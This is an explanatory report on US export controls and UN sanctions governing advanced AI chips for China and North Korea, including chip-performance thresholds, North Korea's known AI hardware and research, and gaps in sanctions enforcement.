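# Export Controls and Sanctions on AI Technology: The United States, China and North Korea

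## How export controls and sanctions treat China and North Korea differently

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Sanctions prohibit dealing with a named state, company or person, and either the UN Security Council or a single government can impose them. The United States applies both measures to China and North Korea. American companies trade with China in most things, but the US government withholds some advanced technology, especially the chips that train and run large AI models. It allows almost no trade with North Korea.

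Two agencies administer most US export controls and sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, runs financial and trade sanctions. Roughly, BIS regulates items and OFAC regulates people, wherever either is located, though BIS also restricts some of what Americans may do for advanced chip plants in China.

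### From classification to licence

An exporter begins by classifying the item. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99, which covers most consumer goods.

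The exporter then checks the destination. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) controls items under the 3A090 entry for reasons of regional stability and anti-terrorism. The regional stability control requires a licence for exports to three groups of countries, except for a set of allies and close partners. One of the three is Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes both China and North Korea. By November 2026 the chip requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). These lists change with diplomacy. In July 2026, BIS announced that it was moving the United Arab Emirates into one of the favoured groups, and it approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence, according to its *News and Updates*.

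Whether an export needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the destination country. BIS maintains an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. Since November 2023, sellers of advanced chips have also needed a licence to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operates elsewhere. BIS restated this rule in May 2026, after what Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes as confusion in the industry.

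Finally, whether an item needs a licence can depend on its use. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an ordinary component can need a licence if it is going into a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement depends largely on what the exporter knows, and the EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is so. A seller who avoids asking can therefore still be liable. If a transaction shows a warning sign, which BIS calls a red flag, the seller must inquire before going ahead.

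If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions attached. If none is available, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. The agency reviews applications under a published policy, which may favour approval, presume denial or require case-by-case review. The policy matters as much as the requirement, because the same item can require a licence for two countries and be approved for one but denied for the other.

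### How US jurisdiction follows an item abroad

BIS's authority extends to reexports, which are shipments of items under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. These can need a licence just as direct shipments from the US can. In February 2026, BIS penalised Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment, about $252 million for reexports to China. The company had sent machines called ion implanters to its subsidiary in South Korea for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List, without applying for a licence. The penalty was the most the statute allows, twice the value of the goods, which were worth about $126 million.

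The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers goods that may never have been in the United States. It has several versions, but under each, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if the plant relied on specified US technology, software or equipment and the product or its buyer is on the relevant list. Between 2020 and 2024, the German company Bosch shipped about $72 million of motion sensors (a type used in phones, watches and cars) and automotive software from outside the United States to Huawei and its affiliates. The rule made these goods subject to the EAR, and Bosch had no licence to supply Huawei, which was on the Entity List. Bosch reported the violations itself and agreed in June 2026 to a penalty of about $36 million, half the value of the goods.

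A version of the rule that BIS issued in January 2025 would have extended the same logic to AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025) explains that the data centre counted as the "plant", so weights produced in a foreign facility equipped with controlled chips would have been subject to the EAR. BIS has since rescinded that version. The same logic can also reach products of China's own industry. In May 2025 the agency warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" the EAR and, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, advised companies to confirm first that their supplier held every authorisation it needed.

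An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in California explains a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague who is a foreign national, US law treats the conversation as an export to that colleague's country, known as a deemed export. Kim, in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, points out that the test is whether the substance of the technology has been revealed. A foreign researcher who reads controlled design files has received an export, but one who runs a program on a powerful chip without learning how the chip works generally has not. Kim regards this as a serious gap, because someone can build up an AI capability through long use of powerful chips without any technology being disclosed.

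### How BIS measures a chip

Whether a chip counts as advanced is mostly a matter of arithmetic. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting each of these as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the largest input to the multiplication. Including it puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, high-precision arithmetic on one scale.

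Take one Nvidia H100, long the standard chip for training large models. By the specifications in Lockwood's *peak FLOPS*, it has 132 processing blocks with 4 tensor cores each, and each core does 512 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. That makes 270,336 per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second the chip reaches about 494.7 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, so

TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

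A datasheet figure in FLOPS (operations per second) already includes the factor of 2, so one can simply multiply the H100's 989.4 teraFLOPS by 16. Multiplying the 8-bit figure, 1,979 teraFLOPS in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, by 8 gives practically the same answer. Nvidia also advertises doubled "sparse" speeds for calculations in which half the values are zero and the chip can skip them, but BIS counts only the dense figure.

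The main control's threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which the H100 exceeds more than threefold. The older A100, at 312 teraFLOPS, has a TPP of 4,992 and only just exceeds it. The control also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon with modern non-planar transistors. This test is aimed at small, dense chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A second tier covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips. In the 2023 text, 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres.

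TPP is a convenient but partial measure. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same computing silicon, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80 and moves data in and out of that memory over 40% faster, which matters a lot for running large models. TPP also measures speed, not how long anyone uses the chip. Kim gives the example of 100 H100s that one organisation runs for two days and another for six months, which results in different capabilities from identical hardware. For groups of chips, BIS adds up the individual figures to get an aggregate TPP. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing power sets a limit of 12 million, equivalent to 758 H100s; The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate of about 750.

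### China: controls above a line

BIS restricts some exports to China rather than all of them. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) says the controls are meant to restrict China's military modernisation and its capacity for human rights abuses, and describes a "scalpel approach" that should interfere with ordinary trade as little as possible. BIS is particularly worried about military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of deliberately blurring commercial and military work, because it makes a civilian buyer hard to tell from a military one.

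Many of the companies and others who commented on the first round of controls objected that the United States was acting alone and that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to escape the rules. One commenter instead wanted far stricter controls, doubting that Washington could influence what happened to equipment once it was in China. BIS told the first group that the threat was too urgent to wait for other countries, and told the other commenter that existing licence conditions already covered transfers inside China. The second answer seems weaker, because someone still has to notice a transfer before those conditions can be enforced.

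Thresholds also encourage companies to design products that fall just below them. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, and Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that it is six times less powerful than the H200. They argue that Washington has never decided whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or only shape the conditions under which it develops, and the history of the rules somewhat supports this view.

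In October 2022 BIS issued the first controls on advanced AI chips for China, along with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 it revised the chip thresholds and added the headquarters test. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with allocations by country, and placed a first control on model weights. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, but it left the older China controls in place. In January 2026 it moved the H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In May 2026 it issued its reminder about the headquarters test. In November 2026 it extended the controls to remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network, and formally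 rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

### North Korea: nearly everything

For North Korea the default is reversed, and BIS's *§ 746.4 North Korea* requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR except food and medicine classified as EAR99. Classification, which decides so much for China, hardly matters here because even ordinary items such as pencils need a licence. BIS adopted this requirement in January 2007, following UN Security Council resolutions, through a notice titled *North Korea* that refers to "virtually all items". The exemption is narrow. Under BIS's guide for exporters, *North Korea export controls*, vitamins and bottled water count as food but chewing gum does not, and spare parts for medical devices need an individual licence.

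The licence requirement still allows some exports. BIS generally approves blankets, heating oil and other humanitarian goods, and a few licence exceptions remain for the news media, international inspectors, gift parcels and personal baggage. It generally refuses arms, luxury goods (including electronic entertainment equipment) and anything that could help nuclear or missile programmes.

BIS restricts computing hardware for North Korea about as tightly as weapons. Under *§ 742.19 Anti-terrorism*, BIS will generally deny an application for any microprocessor that runs at 0.5 gigaFLOPS or more, a speed any current phone exceeds. The limits on whole computers can be compared directly with China's because BIS uses the same older measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, for both countries. In the 2023 control list, an ordinary computer of up to 70 weighted teraFLOPS needs no licence for China, provided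 that it contains no restricted AI chips and that the buyer and use raise no problem. For North Korea, BIS generally denies applications starting at 0.0004 weighted teraFLOPS, a threshold lower by a factor of 175,000.

OFAC sanctions add a second layer of restrictions. The eCFR's *§ 510.206 Prohibited exportation or reexportation of goods, services, or technology* bars anyone in the United States, and any US person anywhere, from supplying goods, services or technology to North Korea without authorisation. OFAC's *§510.405 Exportation and reexportation of goods, services, or technology* extends the ban on services to foreign branches of US entities, and presumes that work done for the North Korean government anywhere in the world benefits North Korea.

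As a result, the rules on renting computing power have differed sharply for the two countries. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that guidance. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could at least argue that it was allowed to rent them in a third country. An American provider with a North Korean customer had no such argument, because renting out a chip is a service and the sanctions on North Korea cover services.

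Teaching also counts as a service. OFAC lets aid groups support North Korean schooling up to secondary level, but this permission excludes mathematics, science, technology, engineering and computer programming, according to OFAC's *North Korea Sanctions*. OFAC also blocks all property of the North Korean government and the ruling Workers' Party that comes under US jurisdiction. The Treasury can cut a foreign bank off from the American financial system if the bank knowingly handles a significant transaction connected with North Korean trade.

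That power over banks is one of the few American tools that works on people with no other tie to the United States. The EAR apply only to items under US jurisdiction, and the OFAC export ban applies to US persons and exports from US soil. Neither applies if a Chinese trader sells a North Korean buyer a computer made without American technology. UN sanctions do apply, because they bind every member state, and China is then responsible for enforcing them.

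### China's three positions

China is the main target of the chip controls. It also shares a long land border with North Korea and, as a UN member and a permanent member of the Security Council, has a duty to enforce the sanctions on that country.

US policies toward China and North Korea can interfere with each other. Suppose BIS licenses a shipment of H200s to a company in China, and one is later offered for sale near the North Korean border. Taking it across would be a reexport requiring a licence that BIS would almost certainly refuse, and UN sanctions oblige China to stop it. But only Chinese officials could inspect the truck carrying it, and Tang and Tran judge that American leverage is inherently limited once chips and users are inside China. Washington is asking Beijing to enforce a ban on North Korea while restricting what Chinese companies may buy, and tighter restrictions may give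 Beijing less reason to help.

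## What AI hardware North Korea has and what it does with it

The strongest public evidence about North Korea's AI hardware concerns chips much older than the H200. North Korean scientists publish some of their work in international journals and sometimes name the processor they used in an experiment. Kim Min-jung, who heads the advanced technology centre at South Korea's government-funded Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), has gathered these mentions in two studies.

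For a June 2026 study, Kim Min-jung read AI papers that researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and the University of Sciences published between 2023 and 2026. She found three American chips in them, according to 羅's report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, which drew on a story by the South Korean agency Yonhap. They were Nvidia's Tesla P100, a server processor; Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2070, a graphics card for gamers; and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a smartphone processor. All three went on sale between 2016 and 2018. Kim concluded that North Korean researchers have at least institute-level servers and consumer graphics cards on which they can repeat experiments, though the country has not necessarily built any large AI facility.

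Kim Min-jung's earlier study, from November 2025, covered papers from that year. The South Korean newspaper 세계일보 reported in *국가안보전략연구원 “北 연구자들 엔비디아 GPU 다수 활용...군사용 전용 가능성* that some papers named an Nvidia model, while others described experiments that assumed the performance of such a card. The latter are weaker evidence, because another chip could have delivered the same performance. Kim called the findings circumstantial evidence that state research institutes were using American chips.

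The main gap in this method is location, because authors who name a chip do not usually say where it was, who owned it or how many there were. A North Korean scientist could have run the experiment while working abroad, on a foreign co-author's machine, or on a rented server. The P100 could plausibly have been rented, since Google and other cloud companies have offered it by the hour. In January 2024, Hyuk Kim warned in 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* that cloud services could undercut controls on physical goods. Renting is less likely for a gaming card or a phone chip, which people mostly own, so at least some of this equipment was probably in North Korea, though the papers do not prove it.

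The papers are also a skewed sample. Weapons laboratories rarely publish in foreign journals, and an author whose institute had just obtained a banned chip would have good reason not to name it. It seems safer to treat the three chips as the minimum available to North Korean researchers than as the best they have.

### The chips against the US thresholds

The P100 came in two versions. Nvidia gives the faster one a peak of 21.2 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers and the slower one 18.7. By the same calculation as for the H100, the faster version has

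TPP = 21.2 × 16 ≈ 339

and the slower about 299. The P100 runs at half that speed on 32-bit numbers and a quarter on 64-bit numbers, so the answer is the same at every precision.

The RTX 2070 takes more care because it also has tensor cores, circuits that do only the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network's work. Its ordinary 16-bit rate of 14.93 teraFLOPS would give a TPP of just 239. But BIS counts the highest rate the chip can theoretically reach, and HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2070 Specs*, a third-party listing, puts the tensor cores at 238.88 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers:

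TPP = 238.88 × 4 ≈ 956

The fourfold difference fits Nvidia's figures for another card of the same generation, which reaches 113.8 teraFLOPS with tensor cores and 28.5 without. Nvidia's own edition of the RTX 2070 runs at 1,710 megahertz rather than 1,620, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s Turing Architecture Explored*. The faster clock would raise its TPP to about 1,010.

Calculating performance density requires the die area, which is 445 square millimetres for the RTX 2070. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* gives 610 square millimetres for the P100.

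| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla P100, faster version | 339 | 0.56 |
| GeForce RTX 2070 | 956 | 2.15 |
| 3A090, main test | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090, test for small, dense chips | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |

The P100 and the RTX 2070 both fall well below even the second tier of 3A090, which covers weaker data-centre chips and starts at a TPP of 1,600. By TPP alone, about 47 P100s or 17 RTX 2070s would equal one H100, but a real cluster would need more because the chips lose time passing data to one another.

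The AI chip controls therefore do not stop anyone from selling these cards in China, as long as neither the buyer nor the use is restricted. Only the embargo bars their sale to North Korea. A computer with one P100 does at most 5.3 teraFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, the basis of BIS's older measure for whole computers. That is far below the 70 weighted teraFLOPS BIS allows for China, but thousands of times the level at which it generally denies applications for North Korea.

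An embargo is hard to enforce on consumer goods. The RTX 2070 cost $599 at its release in October 2018, and gamers all over the world bought it. When BIS licenses an H200 for China, it has a record of the buyer, but nobody keeps such a record for used gaming cards. A market trader in a Chinese border city who sells one for cash has little reason to ask where it is going. Whoever sends the card across the border into North Korea is required to apply for a licence, but is very unlikely to do so.

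Lowering the thresholds would not help much. A threshold low enough to cover a gaming card from 2018 would also cover most newer gaming computers sold in China, and the law on North Korea already covers the card. American jurisdiction can also be uncertain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured both Nvidia chips, so if a card has never been in the United States, BIS has to show that it contains enough American parts or software, or that the foreign direct product rule applies to it.

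### How the chips may have arrived

In June 2026 Kim Min-jung said that the chips might have come from the second-hand market or through third countries. According to 세계일보's report on her November 2025 study, she believed that private brokers in China worked with shell companies registered elsewhere and with shippers and financial channels in Southeast Asia, and that payment was made in cryptocurrency. She said North Korean procurement agents combined this network with two of their established practices, moving cargo between ships at sea and forging shipping documents. She also argued that as the unauthorised trade in AI chips for China grows, North Korea will find it easier to buy powerful chips from the lower tiers of that trade.

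The argument is plausible, but the chips in the papers do little to support it, because a North Korean buyer could get a P100 or an RTX 2070 from an ordinary dealer in China. The buyer would need to smuggle it only across the border into North Korea.

Evidence that North Korea obtains recent high-end chips is much weaker. Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet that relies on informants in North Korea and China, reported that powerful state agencies had ordered top-end graphics processors through North Korean trading companies in China, which smuggle such goods over the border from Liaoning and Jilin provinces. The report is based on one anonymous source and does not name the chip model. Kim Sang-bae, a professor at Seoul National University, wrote in a November 2026 column, *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, that the country lacks advanced AI chips.

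Some later accounts misreport the INSS findings. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) stated in its newsletter that North Korea used chips smuggled into the country, which INSS had called only a possibility. In *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, Patrick wrote that the researchers used an "RTX 2700", a card that Nvidia never sold; he presumably meant the RTX 2070.

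### Speech, faces and video

Most of the research in the INSS studies concerns sound and images. North Korean scientists have worked on speech synthesis, intonation and accent analysis, face recognition, and tracking several moving objects in video. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) summarises the institute's view that these scientists have developed lightweight methods for such tasks since the late 1990s, for settings where power and data are limited. Stimson Center's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (2024) also covers their research on fingerprint and palm recognition.

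North Korean researchers have practical reasons to keep programs small. 윤 (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, lists energy problems, limited hardware and a shortage of data, which he attributes to the country's closed networks. Kim Min-jung takes the appearance of the Snapdragon 820 as a sign that researchers have begun to test their programs on small devices as well as servers. The chip probably did not come from a typical North Korean phone, since most use processors from the Taiwanese company MediaTek, according to Daily NK.

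Some of this work has reached products, according to their makers. In 2020 a North Korean company launched two phones, the Azalea 6 and 7, and claimed that they used neural networks to recognise fingerprints, voices, faces and text. Another firm, Yalu River Technology Development Company, advertised surveillance cameras with similar technology. Hyuk Kim found both claims in promotional material, which indicates what the companies wanted to sell but is poor evidence of how well the technology worked.

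Face recognition can unlock a phone or pick a person out of a crowd, so a paper on it does not by itself show a surveillance programme. Accounts of its use in schools are stronger evidence. Choe Hyun-kyu, a specialist at South Korea's Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, told a forum in May 2026 that North Korean schools had introduced a system that analyses pupils' faces to judge their emotions and attitude in class. The business daily 머니투데이 reported his remarks in *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026). He also described papers on identifying crop pests and on a weather system whose developers reported 20 to 30% smaller forecast errors, but cautioned that North Korean performance claims need checking.

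Choe said that Kim Il Sung University is developing a language model, Ryongma 1.0, with ChatGPT as its benchmark, and that a team there studied the structure of ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA, then published a paper in 2025 on training models more efficiently. *北, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각* (이, 2026) recounts a November 2026 report in the state-run *Pyongyang Times* that the university's AI institute had won first place in a national product contest for its work on generative AI.

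Chip memory gives a rough idea of which models North Korea can run. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, so it would fit on an RTX 2070, which has 8 gigabytes of memory, or a P100, which has 16. The known hardware can therefore run or adapt a small model that someone else has trained, but it is far too limited to train a leading model from scratch. Choe came to much the same view, calling North Korea a "resource-constrained fast follower" that is good at shrinking and altering open-source software but short of the capital for large models.

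### Wargames and reactor fuel

Two papers from 2022 that Hyuk Kim examined come closer to military and nuclear matters. In the first, Ri Jong Hyok and Hwang Chol Hyon used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward, to control a fighter in a simulated battle. The reward depended on whether the program won, what share of the shells it fired hit the enemy, and how much of the battle it survived. Hyuk Kim reads the reference to artillery as a sign that Ri and Hwang had real tactical combat in mind. He adds that they cited a study of simulated air combat whose lead author has ties to Chinese military institutions.

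Neither point is conclusive. The paper does not describe the simulated battlefield or the fighter, its Korean title refers to a "combat game", and anyone can cite a published paper. Hyuk Kim himself describes the work as embryonic and says only that a military extension is plausible. The paper shows that North Korean researchers know the technique, which others have used for both games and air combat, but it is not evidence that the army uses it.

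In the second paper, Ho Il Mun, So Chol and colleagues looked for the best arrangement of fuel in a pressurised water reactor, a common type of nuclear power plant. A bad arrangement lets some fuel rods overheat. They used a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidate arrangements, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats the process. They reported that their version of the algorithm found good arrangements faster than earlier versions did.

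The paper appears to be civilian safety research, and Hyuk Kim presents it that way. He is concerned about the authors' wider expertise in burnup, the way fuel changes as a reactor consumes it, because spent fuel contains plutonium. That is a reason to follow their later work, though the paper is not about weapons. A genetic algorithm does not need an AI chip, so tighter chip controls would hardly have affected the research.

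### Weapons and hacking

Public evidence of AI in North Korean weapons comes mostly from what the regime chooses to show. Kim Sang-bae writes that in October 2026 it publicly demonstrated lightweight AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. He also says that North Korea reportedly uses older server processors, consumer graphics cards and phone chips to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control unmanned systems. This hardware matches the INSS list, but INSS found it in research on subjects such as speech, so it is an inference that weapons in service use it too. In February 2026, 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* described some of the work on autonomous systems and attack drones as still at an early stage. It also cited reports that the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main intelligence agency,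 was setting up an AI unit called Research Center 227 near the universities that train its hackers.

There is better evidence of AI use in hacking, because victims and security companies can examine what the hackers leave behind. The February assessment describes North Korean groups that use AI to write malicious code, debug it and compose deceptive emails, partly with tools built for attackers, such as WormGPT. In August and September 2026, one group, which Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet, produced more than 100 PDF files, each with details about its intended target. The files' metadata showed that the group had made dozens of them within minutes, and Microsoft judged that an AI platform was very likely involved. An ordinary script that fills in a template could work as quickly, so the timing alone does not prove that the group used AI.

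In a November 2026 study reported in VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*, INSS put North Korea's cyber force at about 8,400 people in August 2024. The institute expects AI to let small teams mount attacks that once took many skilled people. It knew of no confirmed case in which North Korean hackers had used AI to carry out a whole operation autonomously, from break-in to theft.

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, an espionage group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, had set up tools for running AI models on its own servers, which would let it work without an outside provider. Genians also found a system that searches documents, including stolen ones, and feeds the relevant passages to a model. According to *Хакери Північної Кореї автоматизували свої атаки за допомогою ШІ*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua that retells a Reuters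 report, the models' developers cannot block such use. The software does not show which chips the group has or which country its servers are in. But small models of this kind run on a single gaming card, so Kimsuky may need nothing better than the hardware that North Korean scientists already name in their papers.

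## UN sanctions on North Korea and China's part in enforcing them

The UN sanctions on North Korea are binding because the Security Council adopted them under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Each member state must write them into its own law and enforce them on its people and in its territory.

The UN Security Council built up the sanctions in resolutions between 2006 and 2017, mostly in response to nuclear tests and missile launches. None of the resolutions mentions artificial intelligence, but they cover much of what an AI project needs, under headings such as machinery, teaching and scientific cooperation.

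The Council also set up the 1718 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, to oversee the sanctions. The committee consists of all 15 Council members and decides by consensus, according to the UN Security Council's page on its work. Any member, including China, can therefore block an exemption or a new name on the blacklist.

### What the resolutions require

Resolution 1718, adopted in October 2006, contains the basic ban on technology transfer. Paragraph 8(a) requires states to prevent their nationals, and anyone on their territory, from supplying North Korea with listed goods and technology for nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and other weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph 8(c) extends the ban to training, advice and services connected with those items. Later resolutions required the Committee to add more dual-use items and update the lists every year.

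Two further rules, known as catch-alls, cover items that are on no list. The first requires a state to block any item it determines could contribute to North Korea's weapons of mass destruction or to other banned activities. The UN Security Council gives no exemptions from this rule. The second requires a state to block any item it determines could directly improve the fighting ability of North Korea's armed forces. This rule does not apply to food or medicine, and a state may also allow goods it finds to be purely humanitarian or for people's livelihood if it notifies the Committee in advance.

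A target-tracking program for drones could fall under the second catch-all even if no list includes it. But under both rules, the state that would have to stop the sale determines whether the rule applies. If Beijing does not find that a program would help the North Korean army, the second catch-all does not require it to stop the sale.

Resolution 2270, of March 2016, covers both teaching and cargo. Paragraph 17 requires states to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans, on their territory or by their nationals, in subjects that could contribute to nuclear weapons or their delivery systems. The named subjects include advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321* (2016) added five more, among them advanced electrical engineering. The sanctions committee's online summary lists only these five, so a university relying on it could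 miss the entry on computer simulation and computer sciences, which matters most for AI. The summary also lists no exemptions. The ban is narrower than the American one, because an ordinary programming course would not usually contribute to a nuclear weapon.

Paragraph 18 of resolution 2270 requires states to inspect all cargo on their territory that is going to or coming from North Korea, including cargo in transit. Resolution 2321 clarifies that this includes travellers' luggage and goods on trains and trucks. An RTX 2070 graphics card fits in a suitcase, so the duty covers the most likely way of carrying one across the border. The rule has no exceptions, but inspecting every bag and truck would take many customs officers.

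Under paragraph 11 of Resolution 2321, states must also suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone officially sponsored by or representing North Korea. That probably covers most North Korean academics, since the state runs the universities. Medical exchanges are exempt. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, a project can go ahead only if the Committee determines that it will not contribute to nuclear or missile programmes. In every other field, the state that wants to cooperate decides this itself and notifies the Committee beforehand.

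Most AI research falls into the last group. A foreign scientist wanting to join the North Korean work on arranging reactor fuel would probably need the Committee's approval. A Chinese university wanting to write a joint paper on face recognition would need only a finding by the Chinese government and a notice to the Committee. The test does not cover surveillance, hacking or conventional weapons, so a state could approve a project in those areas without violating this paragraph of the resolution.

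Paragraph 18 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017) requires states to prohibit all joint ventures and "cooperative entities" with North Korean organisations or individuals, and to close existing ones within 120 days, by 9 January 2018. A jointly owned software company would therefore be illegal. The Council's sanctions committee can approve exceptions in advance, particularly for non-profit public utility projects. The Council exempted existing hydroelectric projects between China and North Korea, and a Russian rail and port project for exporting coal. Resolution 2371 had already banned new joint ventures a month earlier, as Rathbone and Jeydel explain in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*. According to NK News' *What UNSCR 2375 means for North Korea's joint ventures*, the final text of Resolution 2375 was much weaker than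 the draft the United States had shown China and Russia.

The most important provision for hardware is paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017). It requires states to prohibit supplying North Korea with any industrial machinery under chapters 84 and 85 of the Harmonized System, the numbering scheme customs officers worldwide use to classify goods. Chapter 84 includes computers and their parts, while chapter 85 includes integrated circuits and phones. The ban applies regardless of a chip's TPP, its maker's location or any link to the United States. The paragraph's only exception is for spare parts needed to keep North Korea's civilian passenger aircraft safe.

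The words "industrial machinery" leave some room for argument, since few people would describe a gaming card that way. The better reading is that the chapter numbers define the ban, because paragraph 6, which bans North Korean exports, uses the same two chapters and describes them simply as machinery and electrical equipment.

If an inspection finds a banned item, paragraph 20 requires the state to seize it and dispose of it, for example by destroying it or making it unusable. Sending it back to the country it came from does not count as disposal. The Committee can exempt any activity from the sanctions case by case, if the exemption helps aid organisations or otherwise fits the aims of the resolutions.

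Two provisions cover North Koreans working abroad. Resolution 2375 bars states from giving them work permits in connection with their admission to the country, unless the Committee approves in advance. It exempted contracts already signed. Resolution 2397 then required states to send home all North Koreans earning income in their jurisdiction by 22 December 2019, except those who are also nationals of the host state and those it cannot legally return, such as refugees. Both provisions apply more clearly to a North Korean programmer in a Chinese office than to one working from Pyongyang for a foreign client.

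The sanctions apply less clearly to downloaded software and rented chips. A file sent over the internet does not pass through customs, and a company that rents out a server keeps the machine. The catch-alls could cover a transferred program, but none of these paragraphs mentions computing services. The asset freeze may cover them, since it requires states to keep "economic resources", which include intangible assets, from blacklisted organisations. The Reconnaissance General Bureau is on the UN blacklist, so selling it computing time is arguably a violation, though the case is weaker for an ordinary North Korean university.

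Resolution 1540, from 2004, is more general than the sanctions on North Korea. It requires every state to maintain effective controls over the export, transit and reexport of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. It defines these materials by reference to treaties, multilateral arrangements and national control lists. A state that has not put AI chips on its own list can therefore comply without controlling them, unless a treaty or multilateral arrangement covers them.

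### The Panel of Experts and its end

Under the resolutions, governments report on their own compliance. Resolution 2397, for instance, required each state to report within 90 days on the measures it had taken, and to submit two later reports on the North Korean workers it had sent home. From 2009, a Panel of Experts checked such accounts. It gathered evidence from governments and other sources and reported to the Committee twice a year. Its other tasks included helping states that suspected smuggling get shipping records from other countries.

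The Panel had no power to compel anyone, and the Council had only urged states to cooperate with it. Any new blacklisting still needed consensus in the Committee. But the Panel's findings were harder to dismiss as American accusations because Chinese and Russian experts sat on it and its reports were UN documents.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the Panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. China abstained, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. The sanctions themselves have no end date and remain in force.

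The Committee also still exists, but it has struggled to fill its posts. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, noted in its *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) that members had not yet appointed a chair because they were still negotiating over positions. The post was apparently still empty when the group published its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*. In the meantime, whichever country held the Council's monthly presidency was likely to brief members on the sanctions. China held the presidency in May, according to the *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*.

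### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024 eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to fill the gap. They are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. In its first report, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, the MSMT argued in May 2025 that Russia had undermined a system it had once upheld. The next two reports cover technology and China in more depth, although neither is mainly about AI chips.

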